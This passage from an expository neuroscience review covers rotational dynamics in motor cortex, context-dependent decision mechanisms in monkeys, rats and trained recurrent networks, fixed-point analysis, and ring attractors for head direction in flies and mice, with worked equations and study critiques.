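Preparation sets the size A and the starting angle φ, which differ from reach to reach. The speed ω is the same for all reaches. Each cell's firing rate is some mixture ax₁ + bx₂, plus a constant.

If the starting angles are spread evenly around the circle and A is constant, the correlation across reaches between a cell's activity at the start and its activity at time t is cos(ωt), whatever a and b are. The correlation falls from 1 at the start to 0 after a quarter of a turn and −1 after half a turn, when the cell responds most to the reaches it responded to least at the start. The fastest rotations in the monkeys were about 2.5 turns per second, so half a turn took about 200 milliseconds. Each cell's preferences would seem to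 change for no reason, although the whole population followed one fixed rule.

### The jPCA method

Churchland and colleagues trained four monkeys to wait for a signal and then reach for a target on a screen. Two made only straight reaches, and the other two also curved their reaches around barriers. The researchers analysed 469 single neurons recorded with individual electrodes and another 364 recordings from implanted electrode arrays. These formed nine data sets, each covering 27 to 108 kinds of reach. For each neuron, they averaged the firing rate over repetitions of the same reach.

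To look for rotation, they developed a method called jPCA. They first scaled the neurons' activity to similar ranges and subtracted each neuron's average over all reaches at each moment, leaving only the differences between reaches. They took 200 milliseconds of activity from the start of the movement-related response, sampled every 10 milliseconds. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the population activity to the six axes with the most variance, so that six numbers, X, described each state. With only six axes, they were less likely to find an accidental pattern than in the original space, which had a hundred or more dimensions.

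The next step was to estimate how the state changes. The difference between successive samples gives dX/dt, and jPCA looks for the single matrix M that best satisfies

dX/dt = MX

for all reaches and times at once. It requires M to be skew-symmetric, which means that M = −Mᵀ. A 6 × 6 matrix normally has 36 free entries, but a skew-symmetric one has only 15, and it can only produce rotation. To see why, consider the squared distance of the state from the centre. Its rate of change is 2XᵀMX. Since XᵀMX is a single number, it equals its own transpose, XᵀMᵀX, which is −XᵀMX. It must therefore be zero, and the distance cannot change. In two dimensions, the equations are

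dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

In six dimensions, M divides the space into three planes at right angles to one another, each with its own rotation speed. The last step is to plot the activity on the plane with the fastest rotation.

The method returns such a plane for any data, so finding one is not on its own evidence of rotation. One check is to fit a second matrix without the skew-symmetric constraint and compare how well the two predict dX/dt. For the neural data, the rotation-only matrix did nearly as well as the unconstrained one.

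The state also turned in the same direction for every reach, including reaches to opposite sides and reaches that curved in opposite directions. The best plane captured 28 per cent of the variance on average. Most data sets had two or three planes with rotation, which together captured 50 to 70 per cent.

Churchland and colleagues then applied jPCA to simulated cells that encoded the hand's velocity and speed, to others that encoded a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, and to recordings from the monkeys' muscles. None of these rotated consistently. Many rose and fell several times, but a rotation requires two such patterns, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other.

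In the two monkeys that made both fast and slow reaches, the rotations were larger for fast reaches but not faster. The fitted speeds were 8.8 and 12.2 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 and 13.5 for slow ones. This agrees with a model in which a muscle's activity is the sum of two rotations, one fast and one slow, with fixed frequencies. The model's output had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the activity of the deltoid, a shoulder muscle. This fit is less impressive than it sounds because the model had five adjustable numbers for every reach (two sizes, two starting angles and a constant). The fit shows that rotations could drive a muscle during a reach that is not rhythmic, but the researchers did not disturb the neural activity to test whether they do. They also left open which circuits produce the activity.

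### Sequences, waves and phantom oscillations

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, looked for a simpler explanation in one of the same data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach. They found that the neurons peaked one after another in a wave, in roughly the same order for every reach. They then simulated 218 cells whose activity was a single bump of random height, each one a millisecond later than the last. The cells had no preferred direction or other property specific to the motor cortex. At first, jPCA returned only noise, because the simulated conditions were too similar once it had subtracted their average. It produced circles when the wave began earlier in some conditions than in others, but not when all the cells fired together.

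A line of trigonometry explains the result. If cells fire in sequence, each with its own delay θ, then

cos(ωt − θ) = cos θ · cos ωt + sin θ · sin ωt

Each cell's activity is a mixture of the same two patterns, cos ωt and sin ωt, which together trace a circle. Starting the wave at different times gives each condition a different φ. The sequence and the rotation are therefore two descriptions of the same activity. Finding a sequence does not disprove the rotation, but it weakens the argument that the rotation reveals a mechanism, because a sequence can arise in many ways, including from inputs that arrive one after another. However, the simulated cells had nothing like the monkeys' preparatory activity, which predicted where each rotation would begin.

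Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, extended the argument to several other data sets. They distinguish rotation in a single condition, which a travelling wave is enough to produce, from the tendency of many conditions to rotate together, which depends mostly on how variation between conditions compares with variation within each one. They also describe a long dispute over controls. Churchland and colleagues had shuffled their data to show that jPCA does not find rotation everywhere, but later researchers found that this shuffle could not rule out trivial rotations. A stricter shuffle then supported the original claim that the structure was more than a by-product of simpler features. Interpretations have also been loose. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, researchers have used much the same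 idea, that an area keeps track of context, to explain both why activity did not rotate in one area and why it did in another.

PCA can create a problem of its own. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a result by Shinn, who showed in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that smooth signals, or copies of a signal shifted in time, can produce oscillating components even if nothing in the data oscillates. The reason is easiest to see in a long recording. In smooth noise, the covariance between two moments s and t depends only on the gap between them, so we can write it as C(s − t). Multiplying a cosine by this covariance and summing over time gives

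Σₜ C(s − t) cos(ωt) = Ĉ(ω) cos(ωs)

where Ĉ(ω) is a number that depends only on the frequency. The result is the same cosine, only larger or smaller, which is exactly what makes it a principal component. The sine of the same frequency is another, with equal variance, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Slow frequencies come first because smooth signals have most of their variance there. The same caution applies to any smooth path that researchers plot with PCA, including paths through the layers of language models.

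This artefact is unlikely to explain all of the 2012 result, because the simulated velocity cells were also smooth and went through the same PCA, but their activity did not rotate consistently. Dyer and Kording also cite Lebedev and colleagues as evidence that jPCA finds rotations that do not exist. This overstates their result, because the population Lebedev and colleagues simulated did contain a sequence, and the circles disappeared without it.

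### Feedback and grasping

Even a real rotation need not come from connections within the motor cortex. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021), in *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, trained an artificial network to hold a simulated arm in place when something pushed it. The network controlled six muscles and received information about the arm's joints and muscles with a 50-millisecond delay. Its activity rotated, and the best two planes captured 60 per cent of the variance in its output layer. Activity also rotated in networks trained without recurrent connections.

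The simplest case shows how this is possible. If a network's own connections contribute Ax to the rate of change and feedback contributes Kx, then

dx/dt = (A + K)x

Recordings of x reveal only the sum A + K, and the activity can rotate even if A is zero. In the simulation, the signals about the arm's joints rotated, much as a pendulum's position and velocity do. A weighted sum of all the feedback could reproduce the output layer's rotations almost perfectly.

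In monkeys doing a similar task, activity rotated in the motor cortex, where the two best planes captured 63 per cent of the variance of 553 neurons. It also rotated in the parietal cortex and in the somatosensory cortex, which receives signals about touch and the position of the body. However, Churchland and colleagues point out that feedback from the hand's movement cannot cause the first 150 milliseconds or so of the rotation, because the hand has not yet moved. Signals from other brain areas could still cause this early part.

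In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) tested whether rotation also occurs during grasping, as it should if it is the general way the motor cortex produces movement. Monkeys kept their arms still while a robot brought objects towards one hand, and the analysis stopped before the hand touched the object. Rotations were weak or absent. A linear model with an unconstrained matrix also predicted the changes in activity far less well than it did for reaching, so the lack of clear rotation was not just due to grasping using some other kind of linear dynamics.

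The researchers then allowed for nonlinear dynamics by fitting a recurrent network to the recordings and using it to clean up the firing rates. This raised the R² (the share of variance explained) for decoding the arm's movement during reaching from 0.57 to 0.93, but it hardly helped for grasping. They also measured tangling, the extent to which similar states are followed by different changes. A system that follows its own fixed rule should have little tangling, since its present state determines what happens next. Activity in the motor cortex was less tangled than the arm's movement during reaching, but during grasping it was at least as tangled as the hand's movement and about as tangled as activity in the somatosensory cortex.

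The samples for grasping were small. The rotation and tangling results come from 58 and 53 motor cortex neurons in two monkeys, and the results on reading out movement come from separate recordings of 44 and 37 neurons. Suresh and colleagues accept that a much larger sample could reveal dynamics in more dimensions. For now, they suggest that inputs from elsewhere drive motor cortex activity more during grasping than during reaching. In that case, the equation dX/dt = MX describes the motor cortex during reaching, but we would also need to know the inputs, u, to describe it during grasping.

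### Trying to reverse the path

None of these analyses can show whether a population has to follow its usual path or merely tends to. Emily Oby and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025). They used a brain–computer interface, which translates recorded activity into the movement of a cursor on a screen (University of Pittsburgh, *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway*, 2025). The cursor moved in real time, giving rhesus monkeys feedback about the state of their own motor cortex. Some tasks required the activity to follow its natural sequence, and others required it to go backwards or sideways.

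In *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, Pecchia writes that the monkeys could not reverse the sequence, even though they could see what they had to do and would have been rewarded for doing it. Byron Yu, one of the senior researchers, describes the sequences as obligatory over one to two hours.

The rotation equation shows why the task may have been hard. If the activity naturally follows dx/dt = Mx, travelling the same path backwards at the same speed requires dx/dt = −Mx. An input u would have to satisfy Mx + u = −Mx, so u = −2Mx. This input would have to be twice as large as the network's own drive, point the opposite way and change direction continuously along the path. The experiment suggests that the monkeys could not produce such an input, or learn to reverse the activity without it, in the time they had.

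The difficulty of reversing the paths is much better evidence for a constraint than the shape of a curve. Phantom oscillations have no preferred direction, because smooth noise played backwards has the same covariance and therefore the same principal components. If the paths were only such an artefact, reversing them should not have been difficult.

The reversed path is also hard to distinguish from the natural path using a list of features. Both paths pass through the same states, so each state would have the same active features in either direction. A sparse autoencoder, whose training ignores the order of its snapshots, would learn the same dictionary from either path. Researchers could recover the direction by tracking feature strengths over time, but they would then be studying the dynamics as well as the features. Even then, they would learn only which way the activity went, not that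 the monkeys were unable to send it the other way.

The experiment does not show what causes the constraint. The researchers attribute it to the underlying neural circuitry, but that circuitry could include loops through other brain areas, and M in the equation above could be the sum of A and K. The result is also not evidence for a rotation over a firing sequence, since either could be hard to reverse. Weeks of training might also achieve what two hours did not. Yu says a change in the sequences would presumably mean that the animal had learned a new skill or was performing a new computation.

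It is also unclear what the one-way paths do for movement. Aaron Batista, another senior researcher, calls the experiment a "direct causal test", and it tests whether the activity can leave its usual path. But the team only changed what the monkeys had to do for a reward. Inagaki and colleagues, working in mice, pushed the activity off its path to see how a movement changed. The commentary *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (Orsborn, 2025) suggests that the dynamics may both reflect and constrain how the brain computes. A path could be hard to reverse because it carries out a useful computation, or simply because the wiring makes other paths difficult. The team has begun a related project to connect the sequences more directly to physical movements.

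## Choosing by context in monkeys, rats and trained networks

It is hard to tell how the brain ignores irrelevant information, just as it is hard to tell whether the motor cortex generates its own activity or receives it from elsewhere. A brain area that makes decisions might never receive the irrelevant signal, or it might receive the signal and process it in a way that leaves the decision unchanged. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied this question in two monkeys and an artificial network in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Their explanation was very influential, but later work showed that quite different mechanisms can produce nearly the same trajectories of activity.

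### The colour and motion task

On each trial, a monkey watched a patch of moving dots for 750 milliseconds. The dots tended to move left or right and tended to be red or green, and both tendencies varied in strength. The shape and colour of the point the monkey fixed its gaze on signalled whether to judge motion or colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The correct answers for the same dots could therefore be opposite in the two contexts. Both monkeys learned the task well, and the irrelevant property had only a weak effect on their choices.

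Mante and colleagues analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-unit signals, each of which combines the spikes of several cells, from in and around the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements. Single cells had mixed selectivity for choice, context, motion and colour. The researchers therefore reduced the population's activity to its 12 largest principal components and used regression to find four directions within them, one for each variable. Most of the cells were recorded in separate sessions, and the researchers combined them into one population afterwards.

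As a monkey watched the dots, the population's state moved gradually along the choice axis towards one end. It also moved out along the motion and colour axes, going further when the evidence was stronger, and had returned by the time the dots disappeared. These outward movements were only slightly smaller when the signal was irrelevant. Strong motion in the colour context moved the state further along the motion axis than moderate motion did in the motion context, yet it hardly affected the choice. A filter that weakens irrelevant signals before they reach the prefrontal cortex would not explain this.

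The axes also pointed in much the same directions in both contexts. This seemed to rule out context turning the motion signal towards the choice axis, or the choice axis towards the motion signal. The results for colour were less clear in one monkey, because its responses to colour resembled its responses to choice, as they would with an early filter.

To look for another explanation, the researchers trained a recurrent network on a similar task. It received noisy motion and colour signals, plus a context signal, and had to output +1 for one choice and −1 for the other. The training did not specify how the network should ignore the irrelevant signal. The network's trajectories resembled the monkeys', except that the swings along the motion and colour axes lasted as long as the input did.

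### How to find fixed points

The researchers then worked out how the network solved the task by finding its fixed points. One can find attractors by letting a network run until it settles, and completely unstable points by running it backwards, but neither approach finds saddle points. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, instead search for states where the speed is low. If dx/dt = f(x), they minimise

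q(x) = ½‖f(x)‖²

which is half the squared speed. It is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The search starts from many states that the network visits during its task, and changes each one a little at a time to lower q. These changes need not follow the network's own dynamics, so the search can reach a saddle point that the network itself would move away from.

The next step is to linearise the dynamics, which means replacing f near a fixed point x* with its best straight-line approximation. For a small displacement r from x*,

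dr/dt = Mr

where M is the matrix of slopes of f at x*. Each eigenvector of M is a pattern of activity that grows or shrinks at its own rate, which is its eigenvalue. (Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and add rotation.) For example, the saddle point of the two-neuron circuit has eigenvalues of +1 for the difference between the neurons and −1 for their sum, while both attractors have eigenvalues of about −0.83 and −1. On a line attractor, one eigenvalue is zero because nothing pushes the state along the line, and all the others are negative.

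Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 neurons that had learned to remember three values, each either +1 or −1. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each possible combination of values, and the others were unstable. They then gave the network input pulses of increasing strength and found that a saddle point served as the threshold for changing a memory. Stronger pulses brought the network's state closer to the saddle point, until one was strong enough to send it to a different memory.

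Points where the network's state moves very slowly can be as useful as true fixed points. Another network had to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, so it needed to store two numbers. It had only two true fixed points, but it also had a surface of slow points, where the state drifted too little to matter during a trial. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work for more complicated ones.

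### The selection vector

In the network trained on the colour and motion task, Mante and colleagues found two lines of fixed points, one for each context. Each line was approximately a line attractor, with an attractor for each choice at its ends. Relevant evidence moved the state along the line. (Networks trained to judge the sentiment of a text also use line attractors.)

To see how the network ignored irrelevant evidence, the researchers gave it brief pulses of motion or colour while its state rested on one of the lines. Each pulse pushed the state off the line, and the network's dynamics brought it back. The state returned to a different place if the pulse was relevant, but to nearly where it started if the pulse was irrelevant.

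A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let r₁ be the position along the choice axis (1, 0), and suppose that a pulse of motion always moves the state from (0, 0) to (0, 1). In the motion context, let the dynamics be

dr₁/dt = r₂

dr₂/dt = −r₂

Adding the two equations shows that r₁ + r₂ never changes. It equals 1 after the pulse, and r₂ decays to zero, so r₁ must end at 1. In the colour context, let the dynamics be

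dr₁/dt = 0

dr₂/dt = −r₂

Now r₁ never changes, so the same pulse moves the choice by 0.

The selection vector s is the direction for which s · r stays constant after the input stops. It is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, 0) in the colour context. In general, s is a left eigenvector of M with eigenvalue zero, so sᵀM = 0. If we scale s so that moving one unit along the line changes s · r by 1, an input i eventually moves the choice by s · i.

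In both contexts, r₂ = e⁻ᵗ after the pulse. A probe that reads motion from the second axis would therefore give the same reading in both contexts at each moment, although the motion affects the choice in only one. A list of features would include directions for motion and choice but leave out the r₂ term in the equation for dr₁/dt, through which motion affects the choice. Adding a feature for context would not help unless we also knew that context switches this connection on and off.

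In the trained network, the motion and colour inputs also pointed partly along the choice axis. Suppose a pulse moves the state to (½, 1), immediately shifting the choice by ½. If the selection vector is (1, ½), the choice ends at 1, but if it is (1, −½), the choice returns to 0. Similarly, the network enhanced the effect of relevant pulses and reversed the effect of irrelevant ones. A pulse's immediate effect on the choice therefore poorly predicted the final choice.

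### Three mechanisms, in any mixture

The trained network showed that a changing selection vector could solve the task, but not that monkeys solve it in this way. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, worked out what the alternatives are. A signal must have a larger effect on the choice when it is relevant (R) than when it is irrelevant (I), so s_R · i_R must be larger than s_I · i_I. The difference between them is

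s_R · i_R − s_I · i_I = s̄ · Δi + Δs · ī

where a bar means the average over the two contexts and Δ means the relevant value minus the irrelevant one. Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms that the two sides are equal. Δi also has two parts, one along the choice axis and one at right angles to it. Context can therefore change the selection vector, the part of the input along the choice axis, or the part at right angles to it. Any mixture of the three will do as long as the total is positive.

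The following table gives a pure example of each. It extends the two-dimensional example with a third axis that carries a copy of the input but does not affect the choice.

| What context changes | Input when relevant | Input when irrelevant | Selection vector when relevant | Selection vector when irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
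| Input along the choice axis | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Input at right angles to the choice axis | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

In every row, the input moves the choice by 1 when relevant and by 0 when irrelevant. The input's third coordinate is always 1, so a researcher could decode the irrelevant signal equally well in all three cases. Finding that signal in the prefrontal cortex therefore does not show that context leaves the input unchanged.

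The proof assumes that the dynamics are roughly linear near a line attractor and that the attractor points the same way in both contexts. If its direction changes, as another group reported for monkey parietal cortex, a fourth term appears.

Pagan and colleagues tested these ideas in rats. In each trial, a rat heard 1.3 seconds of short, randomly timed tones, each high or low and from the left or the right. In some blocks of trials it had to judge which side played more tones, and in others whether more of the tones were high or low. The researchers recorded 3,495 neurons in two frontal areas of seven rats. As in the monkeys, the population activity clearly reflected the irrelevant evidence. The choice axes in the two contexts differed by only 1.6 degrees on average, which supports the assumption that the choice axis stays the same across contexts.

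While the tones played, choice-related activity followed a nearly straight line, and curved only later. In *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) had also found that activity in the prefrontal cortex followed a straight path during accumulation and then rotated. A line attractor therefore seems a reasonable approximation for the accumulation of evidence, but not for the whole decision.

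Because the tones were separate, Pagan and colleagues could measure how the effect of a single tone develops over time. If context changes the input along the choice axis, relevant and irrelevant tones immediately have different effects on the choice. If it changes either of the other two quantities, the difference starts at zero and grows as the state returns to the line. They found a wide range of patterns. The difference appeared early in some rats and gradually in others, and its timing could vary between location and pitch in the same rat.

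These neural differences predicted differences in behaviour. If the effect of context takes time to develop, context should make little difference to how tones heard just before the choice influence the rat's decision. The researchers measured the neural pattern using tones from the first half of each trial and the behavioural pattern using tones from the second half. Across the seven rats and two kinds of evidence, the slopes of the two patterns were negatively correlated, as the theory had predicted (r = −0.73).

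Such a specific prediction makes the result more convincing than a resemblance between trajectories would. Still, the result rests on 14 data points, and one rat supplied 2,047 of the neurons while another supplied only 54. The recordings also could not distinguish a change in the selection vector from a change in the input at right angles to the choice axis. Silencing one of the frontal areas with light made three rats less accurate, which shows that the area matters for the task but not which mechanism it uses.

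### What training finds and what fits the data

Pagan and colleagues also trained 1,000 recurrent networks on the task, starting from different random weights. Most relied mainly on changing the selection vector, as the network in the monkey study had. The researchers then built networks by hand that used other mixtures. These also performed the task well, and their trajectories looked much like the animals'. Standard training had found only a small part of the range of possible solutions, so agreement among trained networks is weak evidence of which solution a brain uses.

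A network can also change its effective input without filtering anything beforehand. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* (Zhang, Feng and Min, 2025) shows this in networks whose connection matrix has the form mnᵀ/N, where m and n are fixed directions and N is the number of neurons. The recurrent connections respond only to activity along n, so the selection vector points along n in both contexts. But the context signal makes some neurons more sensitive and others less, so the same input produces a different pattern of activity in each context. This pattern overlaps with n much more when the input is relevant. The irrelevant input remains visible in other directions.

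In a direct comparison using the original monkey recordings, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models of the form

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

where x is a short summary of the population's state, u is the input, A contains the internal dynamics and B determines how the input enters. In one model, A changed with context and B did not. In the other, B changed and A did not. The two models predicted activity in conditions left out of the fitting about equally well, and both reproduced the trajectories that Mante and colleagues had described. A model in which only the starting state depended on context did much worse.

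The model with changing inputs needed only modest changes. Irrelevant motion was about 38 per cent weaker than relevant motion, irrelevant colour was about 22 per cent weaker than relevant colour, and the directions of the inputs shifted somewhat. The earlier analysis seemed to rule out this kind of explanation because it judged the changes in the inputs too small to matter, but a small change can have a large effect if it lies along the selection vector.

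Neither model closely matched a single line attractor. The best fits needed 16 to 18 dimensions, and 35 to 55 per cent of their activity patterns decayed slowly, with time constants above 224 milliseconds. In a trained network analysed the same way, about 20 to 22 per cent did. The models also suggest that evidence first enters patterns that rotate and fade fairly quickly, then moves into more persistent ones. The trained network did not have these two phases.

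The monkeys' trajectories are compatible with both models, but an experimenter could try to distinguish the models by briefly stimulating the population. In simulations of the model with changing dynamics, a relevant pulse persists for a while before it fades, whereas in the model with changing inputs it starts to fade immediately.

### A small circuit inside a large network

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, looked for the connections behind the trajectories. Their method extends the formula QAQᵀ, which spreads a small linear circuit over a large population, to circuits whose nodes cannot have negative activity. The population's activity is again y = Qx, with one direction in Q for each node, and the nodes' activity x follows

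dx/dt = −x + f(Ax + Bu)

where f replaces negative values with zero. The method searches for the Q, A and B that best reproduce both the population's activity and its choices.

Langdon and Engel first applied their method to a network of 50 neurons trained on the colour and motion task. The small circuit had eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice, and it explained 96 per cent of the variance in the network's activity. Each sensory node excited the matching choice node. The motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes. Langdon and Engel chose the nodes to match the task's inputs and outputs, which makes the circuit easy to label but limits what the method can discover.

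The evidence for this circuit is strong because Langdon and Engel checked it against the large network's connections. They had fitted the small circuit using only the large network's activity and choices, but its connections had a correlation of 0.89 with QᵀWQ, the projection of the large network's connection matrix W onto the eight directions. They then changed individual connections in the small circuit and made the corresponding changes to W. For example, weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes corresponds to small changes spread across all of W. After these changes, colour began to affect the large network's choices in the motion context, as the small circuit predicted. Langdon and Engel repeated the fitting for 200 trained networks. Connection strengths varied, but context inhibited irrelevant signals in every network.

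The result is compatible with the finding that irrelevant signals are hardly weaker than relevant ones, because the two concern different directions in the same activity. A linear decoder trained to read motion from the 50 neurons found a direction in which irrelevant motion was just as strong as relevant motion. When the researchers pushed activity along this direction, the network's choices hardly changed. A push of the same size along the circuit's motion axis changed them noticeably. If we listed the decoder's direction as the motion feature, we could read motion accurately but would steer the network poorly.

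Langdon and Engel also fitted the model to the recordings from the two monkeys, and again found that context suppressed irrelevant signals. The eight directions explained only 11 and 7 per cent of the total variance in the two animals. When the researchers removed the connections between the model's nodes, the fitted directions showed less suppression of irrelevant signals and explained only about 1 per cent of the variance. Suppression was also weaker when a monkey made a mistake on trials where colour and motion indicated opposite answers. We would expect this if suppression helps the monkeys choose correctly, but nobody has tested this idea by stimulating their brains along these directions.

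A selection vector describes the effect of a small push near a particular fixed point, whereas the small circuit includes the connections that produce this effect and lets us predict what happens when they change. Langdon and Engel also found selection vectors in their trained networks, and concluded that a selection vector is a local, linear description of the inhibitory circuit. Pagan and colleagues, however, classify an idealised circuit of this kind as a change in the input at right angles to the choice axis.

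Part of this disagreement may come from how one defines a neuron's state. Suppose a neuron that signals colour fires at a rate equal to its total input h when h is positive, and is silent otherwise. In the colour context, h starts at 0 and a pulse of colour raises it to 1, so the neuron fires. In the motion context, inhibition lowers h to −2 and the pulse raises it only to −1, so the neuron stays silent. If we describe the neuron by h, the pulse immediately adds 1 in both contexts and only the response of the rest of the network differs, which looks like a change in the selection vector. If we describe it by its firing rate, the pulse has an effect only in the colour context, which looks like a change in the input.

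Mante and colleagues described their network by total inputs, and Pagan and colleagues point out that this made changes in the input impossible to see. When Pagan and colleagues described their own trained networks by firing rates, most of the networks still relied on a changing selection vector, so the choice of description does not fully explain that finding. But for the neuron above, "input change" and "selection vector change" are labels for the same mechanism, and removing the inhibition would let colour through under either description.

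## Rings and tori in the brain's navigation system

An animal has to store an angle to keep track of which way it is facing. Head-direction cells represent this angle in mammals and insects. Each cell fires most when the head points in that cell's preferred direction, wherever the animal is. Theorists suggested decades ago that these cells form a ring attractor, which is a line attractor that closes on itself. The evidence for this in the fruit fly now includes the cells' wiring and experiments that stimulate them directly.

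### A ring attractor with eight cells

In a ring attractor, cells with similar preferred directions excite one another, while broad inhibition keeps the other cells quiet. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, analysed networks of this kind with very few cells. Take eight cells whose preferred directions θ are 45 degrees apart. Cell j receives a total input hⱼ, and its firing rate rⱼ equals hⱼ if that is positive and zero otherwise. With one suitable choice of constants, the network follows

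dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + 0.604 + Σₖ [½ cos(θⱼ − θₖ) − ¼] rₖ

The 0.604 is a steady input to every cell, and the square brackets contain the strength of the connection from cell k to cell j. Neighbours excite each other slightly (+0.10), and cells with opposite preferences inhibit each other strongly (−0.75). If all eight cells start out equally active, any small difference between them grows until the activity forms a single bump. These are the firing rates for three positions of the bump:

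| Position of the bump | 315° cell | 0° cell | 45° cell | 90° cell | Other four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 22.5° | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 45° | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |

The bump sustains itself in all three positions. In the first row, the rates add up to 2.41, so the inhibition (¼ × 2.41) cancels the steady input. The cosine terms add up to cos θⱼ, which is 1 for the 0° cell, 0.71 for its two neighbours and zero or less for the others. Each cell therefore receives the input it needs to keep firing at the same rate. The bump also sustains itself at every position in between, where the state lies on a straight line between the first row and the third. Eight of these line attractors, joined end to end, make up the ring.

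A turning signal moves the bump by adding ½ω sin(θⱼ − θₖ) to each connection. When the bump is at 0°, this adds ω sin θⱼ to the rate of change of hⱼ, which raises the input to the 45° and 90° cells and lowers the input to the 315° cell. The bump moves towards 45° at about ω radians per unit of time and stops when the signal stops. The network can therefore track the animal's direction by adding up its turns.

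Each row of the table is a point on the manifold, and each column contains part of one cell's tuning curve, which gives the cell's firing rate for every direction. The 0° cell is active over half the ring, and the eight overlapping curves tile the whole ring, much as the atoms of a sparse autoencoder can tile a curved shape. The eight cells together identify the direction, but one cell cannot, since a rate of 0.85 in the 0° cell fits both 22.5° and 337.5°. If we draw an arrow for each cell, pointing in its preferred direction and with a length equal to its firing rate, the arrows for the second row add up to one that points to 22.5°.

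Labels such as "45°" therefore describe these cells well, but they leave out what keeps the bump in place. If we raise the ½ in front of the cosine to 0.55, the bump can rest only at the eight preferred directions, and if we lower it to 0.45, only halfway between them. The labels are the same in all three networks, but only the original can hold the bump at every direction. Noorman and colleagues show that only N − 3 strengths of excitation allow this in a network of N cells, and that smaller networks need the strength to be set more precisely. Flies still seem able to hold the bump at any direction. When flies walking in the dark stopped, the bump sometimes stayed in place for several seconds, and it showed no sign of drifting towards particular directions.

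### The fly's compass

The fruit fly's head-direction cells, the E-PG neurons, are physically arranged in a ring. They divide a structure called the ellipsoid body into 16 wedges, and a bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (Turner-Evans et al., 2017) identified a second group of cells, the P-EN neurons, as a likely source of the turning signal. These cells receive input in another structure, the protocerebral bridge, and send output back to the ring, slightly offset from the E-PG neurons. The offset is clockwise for cells on the left side of the bridge and counterclockwise for cells on the right. Stronger activity on one side could therefore push the bump around the ring, as the sine term does in the eight-cell network.

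Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested the ring by using light to create a second bump. As the new bump grew, the original faded away. After they switched off the light, the new bump settled at a natural strength and either stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly around the ring. If the E-PG neurons had been copying a direction stored elsewhere, the original bump should have come back. In a network where separate cells compete to be the only one active, the bump would sometimes have jumped to a distant position instead.

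Kim and colleagues also stimulated two places at once. Enough light at the second place always suppressed the bump at the first, which suggests that the cells inhibit one another. Vivek Jayaraman, one of the researchers, called the circuit "the clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor" in the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017).

The fly also uses the position of the bump to steer. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), researchers briefly stimulated P-EN neurons while a fly was walking steadily in one direction. The bump jumped, and the fly usually soon turned in the direction that would move the bump back. In 40 per cent of trials, the turn returned the bump to its original position. Researchers have thus changed the state on the manifold and seen the behaviour change to match, which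 nobody has done for the prefrontal geometry of colour and motion.

### The ring in mice, awake and asleep

Nobody has yet mapped the connections between head-direction cells in mammals, so researchers have looked for the ring in activity space. One group recorded up to a few dozen cells at a time in the thalamus while mice foraged freely, then searched for the shape of the activity without using the mice's head directions. Their method places a ball around each recorded state and enlarges all the balls together. If the states lie on a ring, a hole appears once neighbouring balls touch, and it lasts until the balls are big enough to fill it.

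The states formed a ring, and position along it closely matched the measured head direction. In one session, this position accounted for about 94 per cent of the covariance between neurons. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* (2024) reports a similar result in a part of the mouse cortex, where tuning curves calculated from position on the ring were equivalent to those from the actual head direction.

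The ring was almost unchanged during REM sleep. Activity moved randomly around it, although the mouse was not turning and received no outside directional signals. If those signals had created the ring, it should have disappeared. Activity that strayed from the ring tended to return, as expected if the ring is an attractor. During other stages of sleep, the ring grew and shrank with the overall level of activity, so the states formed a cone.

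Studying the ring during sleep removes the influence of the senses but does not show which part of the brain maintains it. As in the motor cortex, the dynamics could depend on loops through other areas. The researchers also relied on natural fluctuations to test whether activity returned to the ring. This is weaker evidence than Kim and colleagues obtained by creating a bump themselves.

### The torus of grid cells

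Grid cells, found in and around the entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of many places that form a pattern of equilateral triangles across its environment. Cells in the same group, or module, share the spacing and orientation of this pattern but fire at different points within it.

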